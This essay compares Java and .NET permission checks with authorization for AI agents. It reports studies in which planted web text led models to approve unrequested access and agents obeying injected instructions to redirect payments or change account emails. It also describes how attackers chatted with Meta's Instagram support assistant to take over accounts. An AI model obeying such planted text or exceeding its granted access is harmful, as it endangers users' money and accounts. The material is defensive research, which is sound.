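Developers often add grants to code that was written without permission checks in mind. Suppose a library reads a settings file. When a company turns the checks on, every program that calls the library needs permission to read that file. The company can give all those programs the permission, including ones that should not have it, or a developer can put a grant in the library. According to Pistoia and colleagues, developers have to insert grants to keep permission requirements from spreading up the stack to client code.

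The developers of Eclipse used an analysis tool to find out which permissions each component of its core platform needed and which operations to wrap in privileged blocks. One such block, in the method `evaluate`, reads a system property, which is a named setting of the Java runtime. The property's name depends indirectly on a value in the class `HandlerPersistence`, which belongs to a component without permission to read the property. An attacker who changed that value could therefore influence which property the trusted code reads.

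Removing the privileged block would not solve the problem, because no method of `HandlerPersistence` is on the stack when the check happens. The value labels of information-based access control would reveal the influence, but the developers would still have to decide whether to change the code or trust `HandlerPersistence` with the permission. Pistoia and colleagues present this as a weakness they found in the code and do not report that anyone exploited it.

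### Ten years of Java exploits

Attackers did exploit other exceptions. For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits for flaws cataloged from 2003 to 2013. After testing them and merging duplicates, they had 61 working exploits, 56 of which bypassed Java's restrictions entirely.

Seven of the 61 let the attacker run code that would pass any permission check. Four of these used classes in IBM's version of Java that made a grant and then called a method, where the attacker chose both the method and its arguments. This is a more extreme form of the mistake in the log-file class, where the client could choose only the file.

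The other three used a trusted method chain. The attacker sets up a thread that later runs something the attacker supplied, such as a script, when none of the attacker's own code is on the stack. Every frame in the thread belongs to a trusted library class, so every permission check succeeds. Holzinger and colleagues suggest adding the class that starts a thread to the bottom of the new thread's stack, although they had not examined possible side effects. Java's rule that a thread inherits its parent's callers has a similar purpose but did not stop these exploits.

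A more common weakness involved no explicit grant. Some methods in Java's library skipped the permission check if their immediate caller was trusted, so they still relied on the kind of check that stack inspection was meant to replace. Attackers found trusted classes that would call these methods for them, known as confused deputies, and 22 of the 61 exploits used one.

Holzinger and colleagues take these numbers as a sign that explicit grants are easier to control than implicit ones, but call for more research. Because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one security company, the counts also partly reflect which flaws that company looked for.

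### Open files

Java checks permission when a program opens a file, but not each time the program writes to it. Opening the file produces a handle, an object the program uses to write to the file. Suppose a trusted program opens the password file and passes the handle to code that has no permissions. That code can now change the passwords, because Java's only check took place when that code was not on the stack. Pistoia and colleagues point out that this can also happen by accident, if the trusted program leaves the handle where other code can find it.

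A handle is in effect one of the capabilities that Hardy preferred, so passing one on can be a sensible way to delegate. It is a mistake when the programmer did not mean to delegate. The log-file class keeps the handle inside the method. If the method returned it, any client could write to the log without a permission check. An agent makes the same mistake if its answer contains an access token or a link that works for anyone who has it.

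### Credentials that ignore the requester

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's maker can connect it to another service with their own credentials. The agent then uses those credentials no matter who is using it, and Microsoft warns that this can give users data or capabilities they should not have. The agent behaves like a Java program that runs entirely inside a privileged block. An auditor can search Java code for `doPrivileged` and read each block, but the agent's privilege comes from a setting that applies to everything the connected tool can do.

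Microsoft lets administrators restrict the use of makers' credentials and require users to authenticate before an agent uses its connections. This removes the amplification, including any that the company wanted. For example, an agent could no longer answer a harmless question by using a database that its users may not open.

Some agents can also give themselves new permissions. An agent that operates a browser or a phone may approve a request for access by clicking a button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that in all ten runs, text planted in a web page led Claude Haiku 4.5 to approve access that the task had never mentioned. An earlier OpenAI model did so in four of ten. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on phones with an out-of-place permission request from a calendar app. The models granted it in 6 of 41 trials when their task involved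 a music app, but in 43 of 56 when their task was in the calendar app.

If code tries to grant a permission outside its static rights, Java ignores the grant. A consent page doesn't limit agents this way, because it treats an agent's click as the user's. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a gate outside the model stopped Claude Haiku 4.5's unauthorized approvals.

### Approval compared with Accept

Many agent systems have a person approve risky actions. The nearest equivalent in Abadi and Fournet's model is Accept, which lets trusted code recover rights it lost by running less trusted code. Similarly, an approval can restore an agent's right to make a payment after the agent has read an email from a stranger.

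| | Accept | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The programmer, in advance | The user, while the agent waits |
| What the person vouches for | Everything the block of code may have done | Usually the next action |
| Evidence | Knowledge of the code, and a test of its result | Whatever the prompt shows |
| Most it can allow | Rights held before the block began | Whatever the agent's credentials permit |

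The user may know things that no programmer could, such as whether this supplier is owed money. But the programmer can write a test once and have it run every time, while the user has to pay attention at each prompt.

Approval prompts often show the user very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of those in products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

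A user asked to approve the payment in version B would see a plausible amount and a well-formed account number. To catch the fraud, the user would need to know that the number came from an email and does not match the supplier register. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of background information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

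Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
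| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganized the information, may have had no effect, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They probably also had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users, because half of their prompts contained a violation and ordinary users seldom see that many.

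The study supplied the correct facts, but a real system would have to get them right by itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. An approval also has to apply to the exact action the person saw. One of the 18 developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had approved an action, but the agent did something else.

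### Attention and standing rules

People also become less careful as permission prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

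Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That could explain a low overall rate, but it does not obviously explain the decline during a session. Actual users of the product approved 97 percent of individual prompts, though most of those commands were probably safe. They rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because they disliked the proposed work for reasons unrelated to security.

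Evidence from ordinary work is consistent with a loss of attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. In a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 percent approved them by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time.

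Deciding in advance would be closer to Accept and require fewer prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

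The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The groups' displays and procedures differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say which difference caused the result.

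Standing rules can also be far too broad. Anthropic found that about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had created a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. They have the same flaw as the log-file class, because the user approves a program in advance and the agent later chooses what code that program runs.

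### Releasing quarantined data

Systems that keep untrusted text away from an agent's main model eventually have to release some result from that text. In the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, described earlier, trusted software checks the form of the temporary copy's answer before the main agent receives it. This check resembles Accept more closely than an approval prompt does, because software tests every returned value without relying on a person to stay alert. Unlike Accept, the check restores no rights, because the main agent never lost any.

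Both depend on what the test can detect. The planted account number in version B would pass a test of its format but fail a comparison with the supplier register. Such a comparison requires a trusted record that the untrusted source cannot change.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta had such a record, but its software failed to use it. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask Meta's AI support assistant to send a password reset link to their email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to the attorney general of Nebraska, states that the assistant "functioned as intended". Because of a bug in separate code, the system did not check whether the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. It sent the link to that address regardless, and anyone who received the link could set a new password.

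The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to April 17, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. The true number of victims may be lower, since Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the password resets.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attackers showed their method. They connected from an internet address near the account owner's usual location, asked for a password reset, and opened a chat with the assistant. They then told it to link the account to a new email address, and it sent that address a code for resetting the password. The accounts they took over included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Willison (2026) thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection. The attackers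 asked directly for what they wanted, without hiding instructions in any data.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that the takeovers would have been prevented if the system had refused to change an account's recovery address unless the requester was logged in as the owner. This check would have stopped the attackers, but it would also have turned away the people the assistant was meant to help, since someone who is locked out cannot log in. A check on the whole delegation chain would have had the same result, because neither an attacker nor a locked-out owner has yet shown any right to the account, so the requester and the assistant have no relevant permission in common.

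The system did not check that the email address it was given matched the one on the account. That check would have rejected the attackers' address without establishing who was asking. A stranger could still have requested a reset, but the link would have gone to the owner. An owner who had lost access to both the account and its email address would have needed another way to prove their identity. The log-file class has the same flaw. In both cases, trusted code used its extra rights on a target that an untrusted caller had chosen.

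Attackers trick human support staff into giving away accounts too, according to Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security. Stack Overflow's further suggestion that a human support worker would have become suspicious and refused is therefore less certain.

Once the system had sent a reset link, the link worked much like an open file, because whoever held it could change the password without another identity check. Two-factor authentication added a check at login, and the attackers said their method failed on every account that used it.

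## Can permissions express what the user actually asked for?

Permissions can express part of a request, such as which tools an agent may use and which accounts it may pay. They rarely express why the user wants something done, and the request often omits details the agent has to find out later. .NET had an earlier version of this problem, because its permissions did not match those of the operating system it ran on.

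### .NET permissions and Windows permissions

.NET code runs inside a runtime, which is itself an ordinary Windows process. Abadi and Fournet describe a "deep mismatch" between the two layers. The .NET runtime gave rights to individual pieces of code and could keep two functions in the same process apart, while Windows gave rights to users and processes. Even where both controlled the same thing, such as reading a file, there was no obvious way to translate one layer's rights into the other's.

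The runtime therefore did not translate them. It ran as a highly trusted program, made its own check, and then called Windows with all its privileges, which put it in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. If a programmer had made a careless grant inside .NET, Windows usually could not stop the resulting operation, because the request arrived with the runtime's full rights.

Abadi and Fournet suggested recording where code came from instead of only listing its permissions. If the current rights were exactly those of one Windows user, the runtime could pass on that user's identity. For code from several origins, it could put their identities in a Windows restricted token. Computers in the same Windows domain share these identities, whereas a .NET permission for all files on drive C: refers to one machine. Abadi and Fournet had not built this into .NET.

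Agent pipelines can have the same gap. A company's software may allow an agent to pay only one supplier, while the bank's interface supports only a general permission to pay. The software checks its own rule and then calls the bank with the general permission, so the bank can't detect a mistake in that rule.

Even a perfect translation of the user's request into permissions would leave out its purpose. Permission to write a file covers both saving a document and destroying it. This matters more for agents than it did for Java and .NET functions, whose code largely determined what they would do with a file.

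### Permitted calls that nobody requested

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a PDF containing hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. It uses valid, short-lived credentials, and the delegation chain is intact. The checks establish who is acting or whose authority they are using, but not that the user wanted the change.

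In this example the whole action is unwanted. In version B of the supplier payment, the user wants a payment, and only the account number is wrong. In other cases the call and its arguments are acceptable but the purpose is not. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links.

Several acceptable calls can also do harm together. An agent with a limit of 500 euros per payment could make ten payments of 400 euros. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps, the lack of limits on such combinations and enforcement while the agent runs. The Agentic Principal Chain forbids certain pairs of actions, which covers some combinations but would not detect ten payments of the same type.

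### The trust-authorization mismatch

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") surveys more than 80 papers on agent security. It argues that attacks as different as prompt injection and malicious tool descriptions have a common cause: an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. For example, an agent that has just read an attacker's web page has the same permissions as before. The survey finds that most defenses try to protect what the agent believes or plans, and few change what it is permitted to do.

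Part of the argument is a proof that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate its permissions. Suppose someone instructs an agent to simulate a computer program and delete the system's files only if the program eventually stops. A perfect verifier for agents could then determine whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible. But a runtime check can refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it, without predicting anything, and the same proof would apply to Java programs. The example of reading email is a better argument against fixed permissions, because in that case the runtime check allows the harmful call.

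The proposed remedy is to compare trust with risk before each action and allow it only if

*T_B* × *T_I* / *R_P* ≥ *θ*.

*T_B* is trust in the agent's information, which falls if the source is unreliable, the model is unsure or its answers are inconsistent. *T_I* is trust in the plan, including the tool and what the tool may return. *R_P* is the largest of three risks: exposing confidential data, doing something irreversible, and causing damage that spreads. The agent may proceed if the ratio is high, needs the user's approval if it is intermediate, and is refused if it is low.

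In one example, text hidden in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The trust scores are 0.09 for the information and 0.3 for the plan, and the risk is 1.0. Multiplying the trust scores and dividing by the risk gives a ratio of 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. But trust scores can't exceed 1, so the ratio for a transfer with a risk of 1.0 can't exceed 1 either, and the transfer would fail even if the user had directly ordered it.

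The other example has the same problem. It reconstructs a December 2025 incident in which an AI phone trying to buy tickets tapped the screen so quickly that payment and messaging services froze users' accounts. With a risk of 0.9, the highest possible ratio is 1.11, which is below the threshold of 1.2. Shi and colleagues assigned these scores themselves and did not test the formula on a running system. The examples therefore do not show that the formula can separate wanted payments from unwanted ones.

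### Lists of approved values

A more direct approach is to restrict the arguments to tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit, described earlier, found that common agent packages do not do this by default. The table lists the public code versions the audit covered, by commit number, and how each handles a tool call.

| Package | Commit | Default handling of a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 00ad96c | Finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool |
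| LangGraph | bdb323e | Finds the tool by name and runs it |
| LlamaIndex 0.14.23 | 520aa4e | Checks that the tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | 0b4961f, f54c9e6 | Applies a list of allowed actions and the API key's limits, then forwards values such as the amount and customer |

A format check can reject a missing account number but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not present the findings as vulnerabilities in the packages.

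Mellafe Zuvic's filter, ScopeGate, makes these checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account, must have approved values.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that prevents a service from carrying out the same request twice.
5. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and refuses it if an error occurs.

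In a test, none of 48 handwritten attempts to get around the filter succeeded. These included using look-alike characters in an account number. An earlier prototype had let one attempt through because it checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, and the special value "not a number" does not count as greater than anything.

Mellafe Zuvic also had a model, GLM-5.2, attack the filter for 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. In a simulated payment service, the model Latam-GPT tried to redirect a payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

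These results show that the filter applies its list correctly, but not how often a company's list would be incomplete, since the list in the payment test contained a single merchant's account. If an account is missing, ScopeGate blocks legitimate payments to it. If a bad account is on the list, every payment to it up to the ceiling can go through. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so it would not stop the ten payments of 400 euros.

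The company's operator writes the policy, and Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly. The operator can easily break this rule by accident, for example by copying the list from a supplier register that an agent can update.

### Declared purposes

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate specifies the permitted kinds of action, the records or other resources involved, and the largest permitted effect. The gateway then hides tools the request does not need and checks the details of each proposed call.

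For example, if a user asks for a new entry for 23.50, the gateway rejects an entry for 2,350, even though the agent has general permission to create entries. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one after approval, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion once the user chooses a record.

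Software writes the certificate, using fixed rules, a model or both. It may take authority only from the user's authenticated message, not from attachments, tool results or the agent's memory. Injected text in a document therefore can't directly add a permission, but if the user pastes that text into the request, the software will treat it as the user's own.

Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. A certificate can never allow anything outside the agent's static rights, even if it is wrong. It also keeps the agent within the user's request, but only if the software interpreted the request correctly and the gateway correctly estimates what each call will do. A mistaken certificate can therefore allow anything the agent was already permitted to do.

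In 306 trials with real models, the system carried out no unsafe actions. It did accept unsafe proposals at rates of 9 to 27 percent, but only as drafts that it did not execute. Zhu and Wang count these as failures because a tired or misled reviewer can later approve a draft. An additional correction step eliminated them but made the system substantially less useful. In a separate test with correct certificates prepared in advance, no unsafe proposals got through, so the main difficulty was writing an accurate certificate rather than enforcing it.

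Kale proposes a simpler check for the same purpose. Software outside the model signs a record of the request and the declared operation, and each tool compares that operation with the one it is about to perform. This would stop the email change in the PDF example if the operation had been correctly declared as a summary. It would not stop version B, where the declared and actual operations are both payments.

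Many requests also leave too much open for any certificate to be precise. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the 60 user tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of deliberately open-ended tasks, by how much they specified. It found that 18 fully specified what the agent should do, 30 left some arguments open, and 12 left the action itself open. Ordinary requests may be more specific, but even "pay the supplier's latest invoice" leaves the agent to find the amount and account number.

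### Rules drafted by a model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with incomplete requests by updating its rules during the task. The rules allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. Ordinary software checks each call and refuses any that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules because nobody could write them by hand for every request.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice:

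1. The model drafts rules from the request and the list of tools. They allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account name and posting a message. These rules permit new calls, so they need approval.
3. The lookup returns the account name, and the model restricts posting to that account. This permits fewer calls, so it takes effect automatically.
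4. A recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model proposes a rule that allows this, the rule needs approval.

An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

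Between approvals, the permitted calls can only decrease, much as rights do under history-based access control.

In Progent, the model that drafts the first rules reads only trusted text, but later updates also use tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that an attacker's text in those results could lead Progent to relax its rules. With the solver, this can no longer happen without approval.

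Even with the solver, an automatic update can be unsafe. Suppose the first rules allow a payment to any account because the user did not specify one. In version B, the reader agent then returns the attacker's account number, and the model restricts payments to that account. The new rules permit fewer calls, so they take effect automatically, even though they allow a payment to the attacker and block one to the real supplier. Shi and colleagues did not test this case, and they exclude attacks that need only the permissions required for the user's task.

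#### How well drafted rules work

In the latest results, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, since 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded with updates turned off.

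Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, which would spare users many prompts. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But that test assumed the reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, and people are often less careful. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones, and this resemblance would probably mislead a human reviewer too.

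In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times.

| | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% |
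| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. An attack written to mislead the model that updates the rules succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it, so the result is limited evidence that Progent can resist a skilled attacker.

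*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) measured more directly how much it matters who sets the policy, in a different system. With ideal policies, no attacks succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four environments, even when the attacker knew about the defense and adapted to it. When a model selected the policies, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three environments. Enforcement can be reliable while the policy is wrong, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise distinguishes determinism from correctness.

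Open-ended tasks are harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that nearly all defenses with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled on its tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent was among these defenses, and the problems included badly assigned policies and refusals of legitimate actions.

A model could also judge each call instead of writing rules. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model compares each call with the user's request and refuses the call when it is unsure. The software can label each argument as coming from the user, a particular tool or the model that made the call, and these labels could show the judge that an account number came from the mail tool. But the arguments may contain an attacker's text, which might influence the judge because it is also a model.

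### Combining a list with the request

None of these systems was tested on the supplier payments, so the results below are inferences. The list contains the accounts in the supplier register. The limits drawn from the request could be a certificate or a set of drafted rules. They permit a payment only if the user asked for one, and allow any account if the user did not specify one.

| Situation | List of approved accounts | Limits drawn from the request |
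|---|---|---|
| Version B: the account number is planted | Refuse | Allow |
| Version C: the account comes from the register | Allow | Allow |
| The user wants a mail summary, but the agent pays a registered supplier | Allow | Refuse |
| The user wants to pay a genuine new supplier, whose account number arrived by email | Refuse | Allow |

Requiring a payment to pass both checks would stop version B and the unrequested payment but still allow version C. It would also block payment to the new supplier until someone confirmed the account number independently of the email and added it to the register.

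## Why did Java and .NET drop these checks, and do the reasons apply to agents?

New versions of Java have not supported stack inspection since March 2025. Hardly anyone was using it by then, and it complicated more than a thousand methods in Java's libraries. Microsoft had already left it out of newer versions of .NET, partly because code had too many ways to gain extra rights. Stack inspection also slowed programs down, but this matters little for agents, because a model takes far longer to respond than a permission check takes to run. Two other problems do carry over to agents: policies are hard to write, and permission checks do little against malicious data.

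### What the search cost

Java enforced permissions through the Security Manager, and .NET through Code Access Security (CAS). Each check took time because the runtime had to examine the frames on the stack. Herzog and Shahmehri (2005), in *Performance of the Java security manager*, measured increases in processor time from 5 percent to many times that. Safari Books Online's *Improving security application performance* estimates the overhead at 10 to 15 percent before Java 9.

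In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues timed twelve benchmark programs with and without the Security Manager. They gave all the code every permission, so the checks never refused anything and any difference in running time came only from the checking. Running time changed by less than 4 percent for seven of the programs, and the other five slowed down more.

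| Program | Without checks | With checks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomcat | 48.54 s | 52.54 s | 8% |
| tradebeans | 8.71 s | 10.01 s | 15% |
| luindex | 1.02 s | 1.20 s | 18% |
| pmd | 2.50 s | 3.06 s | 22% |
| tradesoap | 17.94 s | 23.22 s | 29% |

Both systems offered faster checks that protected less. In .NET, a programmer could protect a function with a LinkDemand, which checked only the immediate caller, and only once, when the runtime linked the calling code to the function. If `readFile` had used a LinkDemand, an applet could have read a secret file by calling `displayFile`, as in Fournet and Gordon's example. The programmer had to make sure that no trusted function passed on the access it received.

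Java's equivalents were the library methods described earlier, which skipped a check if their immediate caller was trusted and which attackers often exploited. Holzinger and colleagues found 35 such methods and learned from Oracle that speed was one reason for them. A developer could easily break one by adding a harmless-looking function that called it, because the immediate caller would then always be trusted and the check would be skipped for everyone. Comments in some of the code warned maintainers not to reorganize it.

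Holzinger and colleagues replaced nearly all of these shortcuts with full checks and explicit grants, and no benchmark program ran more than about 1 percent slower. With the Security Manager on, the replaced methods took 2.4 microseconds longer per call on average. A grant ends the search early, so it saves much of the same time as a shortcut. The shortcuts were a known security risk, and by then they made Java almost no faster.

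### Tail calls and small tables

Stack inspection also limits how compilers can optimize a program. A compiler can't always safely discard a function's frame before a tail call, which is a call the function makes as its last action.

Keeping every stack frame for these checks uses the most memory in programs that use tail calls instead of loops. Suppose an applet function ends by calling a library function, which ends by calling the applet function again. If the runtime keeps every frame, the stack grows until memory runs out. Clements and Felleisen report in *A Tail-Recursive Semantics for Stack Inspections* that Java's designers left out tail-call optimization partly because they thought it was incompatible with stack inspection. Microsoft's .NET runtime had the optimization but turned it off where security checks needed the frame.

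Clements and Felleisen proved that the two are compatible. A permission check does not need the whole stack, only whether any frame since the latest grant of that permission lacks it. The runtime can keep this information in a table with one entry per permission:

- A grant sets the entry to "granted".
- A frame whose code lacks the permission sets it to "no".
- A frame whose code has the permission leaves the entry unchanged.

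On a tail call, the runtime updates the table and discards the old frame. In the example above, the table stays the same size however often the two functions call each other. The method gives the same answers as the search in Fournet and Gordon's model, and its memory use grows no faster than that of an ordinary system with tail-call optimization. Both properties were proved for a small model language, and Java's designers had made their choice years earlier.

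Security-passing style, which Wallach and colleagues built into SAFKASI, had already removed the obstacle, though it made programs somewhat slower. Clements and Felleisen object that it requires rewriting every procedure in the system libraries, whereas their own method, they say, changes only the untrusted component. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) describes two ways of inserting the checks into programs, one of which was about as fast as Java's built-in version. Better engineering could therefore have removed much of the performance problem.

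### The work of writing a policy

Developers who used the Security Manager had to list every permission their program needed. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, gives the example of a developer who only wants to stop a program from reading files outside one directory. The policy language had no way to allow everything except reading files, so the developer would also have to grant permission for everything else the program did, such as writing files.

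Libraries made this harder because, without grants, their permission requirements spread to every application that called them. Fournet and Gordon pointed out in 2002 that programmers also have to write code without knowing which static rights it will receive, so a missing permission can stop the program partway through. The easiest solution was to give all the code `AllPermission`, which made the checks pointless. In *JEP 486*, the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, Mullan and Buckley say that most of the few applications that turned it on did this. They base the claim on experience and give no count.

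Researchers tried to generate policies automatically. *Generating Stack-based Access Control Policies* (Li and Le Thanh, 2013) describes an analysis that works out which functions could be on the stack at each check and which permission the check would require. In the paper's example, students and faculty connect to different addresses at a university, and a library logs each connection to a file. The program builds the addresses and the log file's name from strings at run time, so the analysis has to determine which strings each variable could contain. It concludes that the student code needs permission to connect to the student address but not to write to the log, because the library grants that permission.

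Li and Le Thanh's method may give code more permissions than it needs, and they did not report a test on real programs. They wrote that no public tool could generate such policies, and eight years later OpenJDK still listed the lack of tools as an obstacle. Even a perfect tool of this kind would give a program permission for everything it might do, including anything it does by mistake.

Java's developers had to do similar work throughout the libraries. Mullan and Buckley count more than 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to raise them. Even getting the current local time required a grant, because Java reads its time-zone data from a file and the application might not have permission to read files. The developers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind, although almost nobody turned it on.

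### How the two systems ended

CAS exists only in the older .NET Framework. Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003* calls it an unsupported, legacy technology that no longer receives security fixes. From .NET 5 onward, most of its programming interface is obsolete and nearly every permission check succeeds automatically. Microsoft warns that programs that still rely on CAS to block access could have a security hole. Microsoft's *Securing Wrapper Code* also advises against relying on CAS in the old framework to contain code of unknown origin.

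Java retired its system in stages.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| JDK 11 (2018) | Oracle removes the browser plug-in that ran applets |
| Java 17 (2021) | Java marks the Security Manager for removal and warns programs that use it |
| Java 18 (2022) | Programs can't turn it on while running unless the user allows it |
| JDK 24 (2025) | Nobody can turn it on |
| JDK 25 (2025) | Java marks related permission classes for removal |

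OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* describes the last step. Some of the old functions remain so that existing libraries keep working, but `doPrivileged` now just runs the code it receives. Libraries usually check whether a Security Manager is present before they check a permission, and since one is never present now, they skip the permission check. A library that calls Java's main permission check directly is always refused, whereas the equivalent check in .NET nearly always succeeds.

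Both organizations instead recommend operating-system protections such as containers, which restrict what a whole process can reach. Containers are simpler to use, but they don't distinguish between pieces of code in the same process. If an applet and a trusted library shared a container, the container would not detect the applet using the library as a confused deputy.

### Failure, cost or the end of applets

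Microsoft comes closest to admitting that the mechanism failed. It no longer treats CAS as a security boundary because there are "too many cases" in which code gains extra rights. It also says that CAS complicated the runtime and burdened applications that did not use it.

Java's security record was also poor. Holzinger and colleagues cite Cisco reports that attribute 87 percent of web exploits in 2013 and 91 percent in 2014 to Java. But many Java exploits relied on methods that skipped the stack search. The record is therefore stronger evidence against spreading checks across a huge library, where one faulty method can be enough for an attacker, than against requiring every caller to have permission.

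The rule itself also had limits. According to OpenJDK, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software problems on a 2020 industry list. Mullan and Buckley write that most current threats involve malicious data, such as a stored object that does harm when a program loads it. If only trusted code is on the stack when that happens, the stack check passes.

The Security Manager's drawbacks help explain why so few developers used it, but the two Java proposals differ on which mattered most. It was always off by default for programs started from the command line, which JEP 411 attributes to poor performance and JEP 486 to the complexity of the permissions. Complexity is the more convincing explanation, since most of the programs in the benchmarks barely slowed down.

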